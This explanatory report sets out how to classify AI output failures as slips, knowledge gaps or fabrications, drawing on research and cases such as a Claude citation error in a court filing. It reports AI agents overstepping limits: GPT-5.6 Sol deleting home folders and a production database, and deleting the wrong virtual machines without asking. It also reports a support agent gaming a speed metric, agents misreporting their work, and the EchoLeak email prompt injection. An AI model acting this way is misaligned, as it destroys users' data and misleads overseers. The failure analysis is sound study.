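# Classifying AI Output Failures When Developers and Users Disagree

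## What slip, knowledge gap and fabrication mean

Classifying an AI failure means deciding what kind of error a wrong or harmful output was. A failure is an output or action that falls short of a stated standard, such as the facts, the user's instructions, the product's specification or what a user could reasonably expect. Developers use the category to choose a repair, and people who lost money or health because of an output use it to argue about blame and compensation. The usual word for such errors in language models (the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants) is "hallucination", a broad term used loosely for any confident false or unsupported output. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 research papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

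Slip, knowledge gap and fabrication are narrower terms, but all three can seem to fit the same output. In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant when a bridge opened, and the assistant answers 1973 without hedging. The bridge opened in 1937.

Calling this a slip means claiming that the model usually gets the date right under the same conditions but missed it this time. The swapped digits make this seem plausible. If it is true, the error is easy to fix by running the question several times and keeping the most common answer. For example, if each run independently gives 1937 with probability 0.9, the majority of five runs is right about 99% of the time.

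Calling the error a knowledge gap means claiming that no reasonable prompt would get this model to answer 1937. If that is true, taking a majority vote across five runs won't help, because all five will give wrong dates. Someone has to supply the correct date through a search tool, a document or further training.

A fabrication is specific content presented as fact without support, where the model could have abstained. The word implies no intent to deceive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real case similar to the bridge example. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They explain this partly by how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with probability *p* of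 being right scores *p* on average, which is never worse than the zero for abstaining. If a wrong answer lost *k* points, guessing would score better on average than abstaining only when *p* exceeded *k*/(1+*k*), which is three chances in four for a penalty of three points. The repair for fabrication is therefore to change what training and testing reward, so that models are more likely to abstain.

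"Slip" describes how often the error occurs, "knowledge gap" what the model can supply, and "fabrication" what the model did instead of abstaining. The bridge answer can therefore be both a gap and a fabrication, and it may then need two repairs. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that abstaining prevents made-up content but adds no knowledge, while retrieving documents can add it. A slip can also be a fabrication if nothing available to the model supported 1973.

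No failure can be both a slip and a gap, but some are neither. A model might produce 1937 under one phrasing in six, which is too often for a gap and too rarely for a slip. Such cases are not rare. Among questions that a model could answer correctly under some rephrasing, Kim and colleagues report median success rates across thirty paraphrases of only 17% for one model and 13% for another.

### Words borrowed from human error

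The term "slip" comes from psychology. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined it as an action that the person did not intend, and examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In one example, a driver heading for the fish store takes the familiar route home instead and arrives without fish. Norman explained such slips using schemas, organised units of memory that control sequences of action. A slip can occur when the intention is badly formed, when the wrong schema becomes active, or when the right one is triggered at the wrong time.

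The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, turned this into a series of questions, starting with whether the person intended to act and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they did but the goal still wasn't reached, it is a mistake, a fault in the plan. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who does not realise that kidney patients need an adjusted dose has made what Reason calls a knowledge-based mistake, the category closest to a knowledge gap. Violations are a separate class, which *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* describes as deliberate departures from rules or practices that keep a job safe.

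The meaning of "error" has shifted even when applied to people. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, Reason at first used the word only for a planned action that went wrong in execution. The Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* then used it for bad plans as well.

All of these categories assume that the person intended something. In a slip, the person does something other than what they intended. In a lapse, they often forget what they intended, and in a mistake, they carry out a poor intention. A violation is deliberate by definition. Norman tried to record what each person had been thinking at the time, because the same movement can be a slip or exactly what the person meant to do.

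Whether language models have intentions or beliefs is unsettled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models possess the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. A philosophical survey listed on PhilPapers compared two candidate classes of representation inside models with five properties of intentions, and found them intention-like in many respects but different from human intentions in important ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. This definition is workable, but the paper warns that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context.

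A model's slip can be defined as a departure from what it usually outputs under the same conditions, rather than from what it intended, as a person's slip would be. A coder (a person or model that assigns failures to categories) can measure this as a rate without deciding whether the model has intentions. Gaps and fabrications can also be defined without intention. Knowing violations are harder because the model must have acted despite representing the action as contrary to what its user or developer wanted, and an error rate can't replace that representation in the definition.

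Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication" to "hallucination". Others favour "confabulation", a clinical term for the false stories that some patients tell, without meaning to deceive, when a memory is missing.

### Four bases for classification

Reason observed that different taxonomies serve different purposes. People classify AI failures in at least four ways: by how the output looks, what mechanism inside the system produced it, where in the chain the error entered, and who is responsible. Many arguments about labels come from mixing these ways of classifying.

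Classifying a failure by its appearance requires only the output and something to compare it with. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard pair of terms. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the article gave 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a line about Chinese vaccine trials that the article never mentioned, and it may well be true. The survey also separates faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world).

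*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction assumes a single explicit input. Chatbots often have none. Later authors adapted the terms in incompatible ways. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) divide hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the instructions, the supplied context or the output's own logic. Bang and colleagues keep "extrinsic" but redefine it as inconsistent with the training data. By their definition, if a model whose training data end in September 2023 says in late 2024 that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is wrong but not a hallucination.

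The bridge answer changes its name accordingly, though its wording stays the same:

| Circumstances of the answer "1973" | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User attached a leaflet that gives 1937 | Intrinsic | Faithfulness error, and a factuality error too | Intrinsic |
| No attachment; training data give only 1937 | Intrinsic, if world knowledge counts as the source | Factuality error | Extrinsic |
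| No attachment; some training data give 1973 | Intrinsic, if world knowledge counts as the source | Factuality error | No hallucination, but factually wrong |
| User attached a leaflet that misprints 1973 | Faithful, so no hallucination | Factuality error | No hallucination, but factually wrong |

The last column can no longer be judged by appearance, because a user with a transcript cannot look up what the training data contained. Even Bang and colleagues had to assume for their tests that it included Wikipedia. The meaning of "fabrication" shifts in a similar way. Huang and colleagues use "factual fabrication" for claims that nobody can verify, such as the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" that never existed. They call a wrong date for a real bridge a "factual contradiction", even if the model had no support for the date.

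A failure's mechanism is what happened inside the system, which is hard to infer from the failure's outward form. Norman complained that sorting errors into omissions, commissions and substitutions does not help explain what caused them. Reason traced a single omitted action to four possible points: planning, storing the intention, execution and checking. For language models, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes: a wrong internal picture of the world, a bad plan built on a correct picture, and training that rewards confident answers despite uncertainty. Either the wrong picture or the misplaced reward could produce 1973.

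A wrong answer also does not prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that when one Claude configuration chose between two candidates, about 61% of its errors were on questions whose component facts it answered correctly when asked about them separately.

The error may enter the chain through the model, its data, a tool, the prompt or the user. Perhaps the search tool returned a page about another bridge of the same name. Perhaps the deployer, the company that put the model into a product, wrote a prompt that demands a date in every answer. Or perhaps the user meant the old bridge but typed the name of its replacement, which did open in 1973. Several of these can be true at once. Norman thought most human slips have multiple causes, and there is little reason to expect a chain of software to be simpler. A form that allows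 only one cause will therefore force some false entries.

Responsibility is about who should have prevented the error and who must now put it right. Where the error arose doesn't settle this, because the wrong page may have come from the search supplier while the deployer had promised its customers to check every date. The amount of damage doesn't settle it either. James Reason saw that managers, journalists and lawyers tended to assume a fatal outcome must have had a monumental blunder behind it, when the cause was often a commonplace slip. The same error inside the model, such as a wrong opening date, would lose a point in a pub quiz but could do much more harm in an engineer's estimate of how far the steel has aged. Legal liability adds rules of its own.

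### Agreement, truth and the four disputes

Suppose ten coders receive the bridge transcript and a rule that swapped digits indicate a slip. All ten write "slip". Their coding is reliable because another coder with the same rule would repeat it. But if no prompt can get 1937 from the model, all ten labels are wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure only reliability. They still matter, because when two coders label the same answer in incompatible ways, at least one of them is mistaken.

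Harvey and colleagues drew on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers to identify five sources of trouble in labelling: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Ten interviews is a small sample, but the list is useful for choosing a remedy. The bridge transcript is a case of impossibility, because a single output doesn't show how often the error recurs. Training the coders better would not help, but rerunning the model might settle the question in minutes.

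The choice of annotators can affect results more than it seems to. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared an automatic judge of summaries with two panels of human raters. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. The judge appeared strongly validated when compared with one panel but was uncorrelated with the other. This result comes from a single dataset, and the cause of the split is unknown. Still, a developer's staff and a group of users could presumably each label failures consistently yet disagree with each other, and neither side's consistency would show that it was right.

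A quarrel over a label may really be about any of four things, and different evidence settles each.

- **Whether anything failed.** Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that an error, and one who works on factual questions might call it correct. They need to agree on a standard before they look at anything else.
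- **What happened.** Did the assistant say 1973 flatly, or add that it was unsure? Had the user attached a leaflet? Logs answer this, if somebody kept them.
- **Why it happened.** Slip and gap belong here, along with the mechanism and the place in the chain. The evidence comes from reruns, from tests of what the model can supply, and from access to the tools and prompts involved.
- **Who must answer for it.** This turns on promises, duties and law as well as on the facts.

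A developer who calls an error a "slip" and a user who calls it a "fabrication" may agree on the facts. For example, the developer may show that the model gives the correct year, 1937, in nineteen of twenty reruns. The user, who relied on a wrong answer, can accept that figure and still want a refund.

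## Establishing what failed, and by whose standard

Before choosing between slip, knowledge gap and fabrication, a coder needs to save the evidence, state the standard that the output fell short of, and describe the failure without naming a cause, in that order. Saving the evidence comes first because some of it disappears within weeks. If the first description already contains the word "fabrication", people find it harder to ask later whether that is what happened.

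### Saving the evidence

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out what an investigator would need. Their subject is agents, AI systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, but most of their advice applies to chatbots too. They sort possible causes into three kinds:

- System factors are in place before anyone uses the product. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools.
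- Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that was down or a web page with false content.
- Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent did with its inputs: it missed something, misunderstood it, chose badly, or carried out a sound choice badly.

Ezell and colleagues define "cognitive" errors as observable flaws in outputs and behaviour, and make no claim about human-like thought, although the word seems to presume a mind.

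One failure can involve all three. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The scaffolding did not filter out the instructions, the inbox contained the malicious email, and the model acted on it. Ezell and colleagues could establish this from public advisories, but they could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Telling these very different failures apart requires the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces (the working text that some models write before they answer or act).

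The table below condenses their list of what to keep. The user's aim, in the second row, is an addition to it.

| What to save | Who usually has it | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt, earlier turns, attached files | User and developer | What the user asked for, and what the output had to agree with |
| The user's aim, and why the output was no use | User | Which standard applies |
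| System prompt and scaffolding code | Developer or deployer | Whether standing instructions pushed towards the error |
| Exact model version, temperature (how random the output is) and random seed | Developer or deployer | Whether a rerun repeats the original conditions |
| Retrieved documents and web pages, as they stood that day | Deployer, sometimes the user | Whether the error came from a source |
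| Tool calls, results and error messages, with times | Developer or deployer; the user, if the agent ran on the user's machine | What the system did, and in what order |
| Reasoning trace | Developer | Candidate explanations |
| Permissions granted, account settings, installed software | User | What the agent could reach |

The rows on product names and reasoning traces need caveats. A product name does not identify the model version, because developers change models and system prompts behind the same name. If nobody recorded the version and settings, resampling (running the model again from the same point) may test a different system from the one that failed. Reasoning traces can contain a bad plan in plain words, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the output.

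A user who complains after six weeks may find that the developer has no log of the conversation. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Saving the conversation's identifier along with the text helps, since OpenAI, for one, can use it to find the matching logs.

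Even people who set out to keep transcripts lose some. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot in which students submitted links to their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers had to drop 12 of the 206 reports because the links no longer worked.

### Stating the standard

The standard should be a sentence that somebody else could check. For the bridge answer of 1973, it could be "The assistant should give the year in which the present bridge opened to traffic", which settles in advance which bridge and which event count. "The answer was wrong" is not enough. The same output could also be judged by other standards, since the user might have written "answer only if you're sure", or the deployer might have promised that every date came from an official register. Where two standards conflict, as they do with the misprinted leaflet, the record should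 include both.

Software engineers have long had this argument about bugs and features. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source Java projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were actually requests for new features, corrections to documentation, or internal tidying of the code. The wrong labels also affected research that relied on them, because 39% of the files marked as defective in such data had never contained a bug.

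The researchers decided what counted as a bug by reading each report against a fixed set of rules, which required that a bug call for a corrective change to what the code does. That is a maintainer's standard, and a reasonable one for predicting where defects occur. But the third of reports that failed it may still have described real problems for the people who filed them. Someone whose report ended in a documentation fix, for example, may well have followed the old documentation and lost a day's work. The figure of one third therefore measures how often a report's first label fails this particular rule, and a rule written for users would have given a different figure.

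Any count of AI failures depends on whose standard is used. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville et al., 2026) covers cases in which an agent carried out a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. Its standard is the user's expectation of how the agent should behave, so it excludes pure limits of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. An agent that rewrites a file it was only supposed to comment on fails by this standard even if the rewrite is excellent, but a developer who scores only the finished file would record a success.

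### Describing the failure without a cause

For the bridge example, a usable description is: "The user asked when the bridge opened. The assistant answered 1973 without qualification. The attached leaflet gives 1937." It includes the request, the output and the source that the output contradicts. It leaves out "hallucinated", "misread", "glitched" and "lied" because each is a theory about the cause.

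Ready-made category names can lead people to assume a cause without noticing. MANDATE, the taxonomy in *Babysitting AI Agents*, has a category called "deceptive optimization". One of its examples is a support agent whose owner measured it on speed. The agent marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A neutral description would include only those facts, because the ticket log would look the same whether the agent exploited the measure or treated sending a reply as resolving the ticket.

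A record that leaves out the cause should still include the circumstances. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. One began with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. Recording both as "collision, injury" avoids naming a cause, but it also omits the details an investigator would need to find one.

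### What users report

Users and developers can both be right about what they see and still disagree about what went wrong. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how the company checked complaints about Codex, its coding agent, against its own data. Users said tasks were taking much longer than expected, but OpenAI's measurements showed that latency, the delay in the system's responses, had improved. Staff then read a few of the sessions behind the complaints and noticed the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. The users were right about the long wait, but the company's measurements did not show the reason for it.

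Users generally see an AI system's output and its consequences, but little of what produced them. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States short scenarios based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, for instance in how a developer collected its data. Classifying failures isn't easy for experts either. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios to illustrate known types of failure. After eight specialists reviewed them, the researchers moved two to a different type and noted other plausible types for four more.

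The MANDATE study is the largest attempt to build categories from users' own accounts of agents. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 users made in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up a first set of categories by hand from 120 posts, used a language model to look for missing ones, and arrived at 23 categories in seven groups. A model then sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The most common failure was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of work (11.5%) and misreporting what the agent had done (10.3%).

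To check the sorting, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's answers. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.71, which is respectable for 23 categories plus "no failure". They then agreed on a final set of labels and compared the model's answers with it. About 95% of the categories the model assigned were correct, but it found only 66% of the cases. The 6,623 figure therefore undercounts even what Reddit users wrote.

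It also doesn't show how often these failures happen, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They followed up with 73 experienced users and first asked each to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and all the answers together covered 14 of the 23 categories. When the same users read concrete scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each category. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across categories, neither how often users recalled a failure unaided nor its ranking on Reddit had any detectable correlation with how many people reported experiencing it.

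The participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability. Failures rated both severe and hard to notice included agents that bypass security controls, take drastic steps without asking, or claim to have done work they have not done. These are ratings of written scenarios, with 14 to 17 people per category, and nobody measured actual detection. If the ratings are roughly right, a file of user complaints will miss the most harmful failures most often. The scenario figures partly share this weakness, since people can report having experienced a failure only if they noticed it.

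Where people complain matters too. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, found that Reddit discussions linked GPT models more with safety and fairness, Gemini with privacy and Claude with security. These differences presumably reflect both the products and the people who post about them, and we can't separate the two from the posts alone.

App reviews represent a broader public but give much less detail. For *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues started with 3 million reviews of 90 AI-powered mobile apps, written between 2022 and 2024. Keyword filters cut these to about 20,000, and two researchers read 1,000 of them and confirmed 350 as reports of hallucination. Of these 350, 38% concerned factual errors, 25% nonsense or irrelevant output, and 15% invented content, such as a recipe app listing a spice that doesn't exist.

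This study's main estimate, that 1.75% of the filtered reviews report hallucinations, should not be used. The researchers divided the 350 reviews they found to report hallucinations by all 20,000 filtered reviews, which would be correct only if the 19,000 they did not read contained none. Among the 1,000 they read, the share was 35%. The paper also gives its filter a precision of 0.65, meaning that 65% of the flagged reviews were genuine, which is hard to reconcile with 350 out of 1,000. It also describes the 1,000 as a stratified random sample in one place and as the top of a ranked list in another.

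The category shares are more useful, as a record of how users describe errors. Massenon and colleagues separated "invented" from merely "incorrect" partly by whether the user perceived the app as making things up, and the filter searched for phrases such as "made up" and "bot is lying". A review saying that an app invented a fact is good evidence that the statement was wrong and that the user felt deceived. It is very weak evidence about whether the model had any support for the statement, which is what separates a fabrication from other errors.

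### What transcripts leave out

The obvious remedy is to read the conversations instead of the complaints. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, did this for 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, using Claude Opus 4.6 to label them. The model marked 62,557 conversations as containing a failure. Of these, 12% were visible, 9% were mixed, and in the remaining 79%, or 49% of all the conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. On these figures, a company that waits for complaints or angry replies would miss most failures.

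Almost two thirds of the conversations had a single user turn, so the user never responded to the answer and had no occasion to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls from 79% to 50%, which is still a lot and seems the fairer number for users who had a chance to speak up.

The other difficulty is how the model identified failed conversations. The most common pattern in the data is an abrupt departure by the user, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway. But people also leave when they have what they came for, and it is often impossible to tell the two apart from a transcript. The researchers compared Claude's labels with those of a second model, GPT-5.4. When the two models labelled the raw transcripts, kappa for whether and how a conversation failed was 0.62. Kappa rose to 0.84 when they worked instead from a short list of tags that models had already extracted from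 each conversation, and the study adopted this method. Two models working from the same tags will naturally agree more often, but their labels won't necessarily be more accurate.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-turn prompts. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The second finding means little, because no user replied to the new answers.

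The 26 students in the MonitrLLM pilot installed a browser extension. For each ChatGPT conversation they chose to submit, they wrote down what they had wanted and how it had gone, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Two researchers read these notes before the transcripts. They recorded a failure only if the note or the score showed that the student's goal had not been met, however bad the transcript looked.

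By that rule, 45 of 194 conversations (about 23%) failed, although average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5. In one case, a student had 16 follow-up exchanges, rated the conversation a 4, and noted that about a tenth of it had been inaccurate. Nothing in the transcript marked it as a failure. Another student found that some section numbers came from an older edition of a text. A coder with only the transcript would not have known which edition the student was using.

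Ojewale and colleagues coded 11 of the 45 failures as unspecified dissatisfaction because neither the notes nor the transcript revealed a mechanism. A codebook needs a category for such cases. Without one, coders will put them in the nearest category, and the other categories will look better supported than they are.

The MonitrLLM rule has the opposite weakness to the one in *Invisible Failures*. A student who believed a false answer would have reported success, so the seven factual errors in the data are a minimum. The students also chose which conversations to submit. The two studies' failure rates, 23% and 63%, can't be compared to decide which study measured failure better, because the models, users and standards were different. MonitrLLM required the user to signal a failure, while in *Invisible Failures* a model could identify one that the user never mentioned. A coder classifying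 a single disputed case doesn't have to choose one standard, and can ask the user what they wanted, read the transcript, and check the output against the facts.

### A citation in a court filing

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a group of music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over song lyrics. In April 2025 Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted a declaration about how large a sample of Claude conversations the parties needed to examine. One of its footnotes cited an article in *The American Statistician*. At a hearing in May, the publishers' lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, called the citation a complete fabrication. He said he had checked with one of the named authors and with the journal, and no such article existed. He suspected that Chen had used Claude, and did not accuse her of inventing the citation herself.

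Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins acting for Anthropic, gave the other side's account in a declaration of 15 May. The firm had found a real article that supported Chen's point. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm checked its citations by hand but missed this, as well as wording errors introduced into other citations when Claude formatted them. Anthropic's lawyers called the episode an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority.

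Oppenheim's statement was true of the article as the footnote named it, and Dukanovic's was true of the article behind the link. Oppenheim expected the work named in a citation to exist, while the defence expected a real source to support the claim. Lawyers generally need a citation to meet both standards, since a judge should be able to find an article by its title and authors. Both sides could have agreed to this description: "The user supplied a link to a real article and requested a formatted citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link with a title and authors that do not belong to the article. A manual check did not detect the difference."

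"Fabrication" also had two meanings here. In court, it suggests that somebody made up an authority. In the narrower sense of unsupported content, it may fit the title and the authors even though the article was real. That depends on whether Claude opened the link, which neither label addresses. If Claude had only the web address, it had no support for the names and could have asked for them. If it opened the page, the correct names were available and it replaced them with others, which looks more like a failure of faithfulness to a source. A log of tool calls from that session would show which happened.

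The failure of the human check is separate and has its own standard. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen wrote later that month that it was unclear how a completely changed title could have got past a person checking citations. She treated the error as an AI hallucination and struck the part of the declaration that relied on it. A record that covers only what Claude returned would omit the citation check, where someone with the link could have caught the error in a minute.

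### Deleted files

In July 2026 several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model for programming, had destroyed their data. Matt Shumer, who runs the start-up OthersideAI, lost nearly all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database, a sub-agent (a helper process that the main agent starts) was reviewing work when it ran a command to delete Shumer's home folder and everything in it. Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live data behind an app. 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that Lemos had asked only for a small set of test data. The agent produced it, ran its tests, and then began cleaning up data that nobody had told it to touch.

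Within days, OpenAI gave an explanation in a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team (reproduced in Willison, 2026). After looking into "a handful of reports", the company found that the deletions most commonly occurred when the user had given Codex full access to the machine, without a sandbox (an isolated area where commands can't damage anything outside it) or automatic review of risky actions. In these cases, the model tried to point $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. In Sottiaux's words, it then "makes an honest mistake" and deletes $HOME instead.

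A program sets up a scratch folder, does its work and then deletes the folder. If the variable still holds its original value when the deletion runs, the command removes everything the user owns. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI's Sottiaux called the behaviour undesirable even for users who had deliberately switched the protections off. He promised safer default guidance, further safeguards and a full post-mortem. Both sides therefore agreed that something had failed, and they roughly agreed on the standard, which was that permission to access every file does not include permission to delete them.

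They also agreed about the word more than the headlines suggested. Shumer himself wrote that the model had deleted his files accidentally. But OpenAI's own system card, a document describing the model's tests that the company had published two weeks before the release, makes the question harder. According to *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), OpenAI warned in the card that the model could be overeager to finish a task and could treat any action as allowed unless the user had clearly forbidden it. OpenAI classed this as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people want from the system. In one example, a user told the model to delete three virtual machines numbered 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and later admitted that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

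"Honest mistake" and "overeager" are different explanations and call for different fixes. A wrongly resolved variable is an error in carrying out a plan, and a check before deletion could catch it. Choosing three other machines is a bad plan carried out as intended, which a check on variables wouldn't catch. "Honest" also makes a claim about intent, as it did when Anthropic's lawyers applied it to the citation, and the text of a deletion command can't show whether that claim is true.

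Third parties were no better able to identify the cause. The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* attributes the harm to "malfunction and misalignment", which covers both explanations. An AI system wrote that text from news coverage. 李 cautions that a few users' reports can't show that the model alone was at fault, since many other things can make such a system misbehave.

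The public evidence about Shumer's Mac is fairly good, since it includes a command, a target and a mechanism that fits them. But accounts differ on who stopped the process. According to the AI Incident Database, Shumer did. According to the model's explanation to him, as 鹭羽 gives it in Chinese, the model noticed the process and stopped it. Timestamps would show who did, and are better evidence than an account the model wrote afterwards.

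Lemos's case fits OpenAI's explanation less well. Deleting a home folder would destroy a database only if the database was stored there, and production data is usually stored on another machine. Sottiaux said "most commonly", which allows for other causes. The reported sequence, a finished task followed by an unrequested clean-up, looks closer to the system card's warning than to a misdirected variable, but that is a guess based on a news report. Without the commands from the session, the entry for Lemos should record that the agent deleted a production database after completing the requested task, and that the cause has not been established.

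## Testing whether the model had the knowledge

A neutral description of the bridge error doesn't establish whether the model could have answered 1937. To look for evidence, the coder can run the original prompt again, reword the question, ask for the component facts separately, give the model the option not to answer, or examine its internal states. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can try most of these tests, but examining internal states requires the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which the developers of most leading commercial models keep private.

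### Running the original prompt again

To check whether the error was a slip, the coder restores the system prompt, earlier turns, attachments, model version and temperature, runs the prompt perhaps twenty times, and counts the right answers. If seventeen runs give the right answer, 1937, the error looks like a slip. The temperature has to match because at zero the model almost always picks the most likely next word, so the twenty runs would be nearly identical.

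A low count is harder to interpret. It shows that this prompt rarely gets the right answer from this model, but another prompt might do better. (Resampling can also help to test an agent's motives, which takes more than a count of correct answers.)

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used repeated runs to sort errors by whether the model had the knowledge. They put general-knowledge questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, to three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took six answers to each question, one generated by picking the most likely word at each step and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A model counted as knowing the answer if all six were correct, and as not knowing it if none were. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between. Llama 3.1 8B got 66% of the TriviaQA questions right every time and 31% wrong every time.

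Each model was then asked again the questions it had answered correctly six times out of six, but with a different surrounding prompt. Between 4% and 14% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Some of the new prompts invited carelessness, such as a story about a student who only needs to pass. But ordinary requests for accurate answers caused nearly as many errors. When Llama was instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

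So a model can give a wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly under another prompt. To classify the Arctic fox answer as a slip, though, a coder would have to rerun the prompt containing the accuracy instruction and find that it usually produces the polar bear.

Six answers are also too few to settle a single disputed case. If we treat them as independent draws, six correct out of six is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 61%, and none out of six with a rate as high as 39%. A few wrong labels in each group have little effect on the results of a study of thousands of questions, but a single wrong label could decide whether a user gets a refund.

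### Asking in other words

A model has a knowledge gap if no reasonable prompt gets it to produce the information. Repeating one prompt can't establish this, so the coder needs to ask for the same information in different words, which is called re-elicitation.

Kim and colleagues based their classification on this. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions without access to documents, then retested each question with 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five randomness settings. If any combination produced the correct answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation". If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, they classified the error as expressed uncertainty.

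The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question in psychology: how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? Many people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. When the instructions always required an answer, 62% of the models' errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty.

A confabulation in this sense is close to a knowledge gap, but a semantic illusion is much broader than a slip because it requires only one correct answer. Both models typically answered fewer than one in five rephrasings correctly, which is far from "usually right".

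The distinction does help predict which repairs work. Seven methods that detect errors from signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, which is still low for errors that outside knowledge is expected to fix. Kim and colleagues suspect that these methods often fail to fetch the missing fact.

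Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8), though some of that agreement was guaranteed because the ten came from the same 30. Adding paraphrases can only change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, because one correct answer is enough to change it and later failures don't change it back. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on what the models can't reach. In a dispute, this rule favours whoever is willing to keep rephrasing. A developer who tries 200 versions and reports the one that worked has shown very little, so the record should include the number of versions tried.

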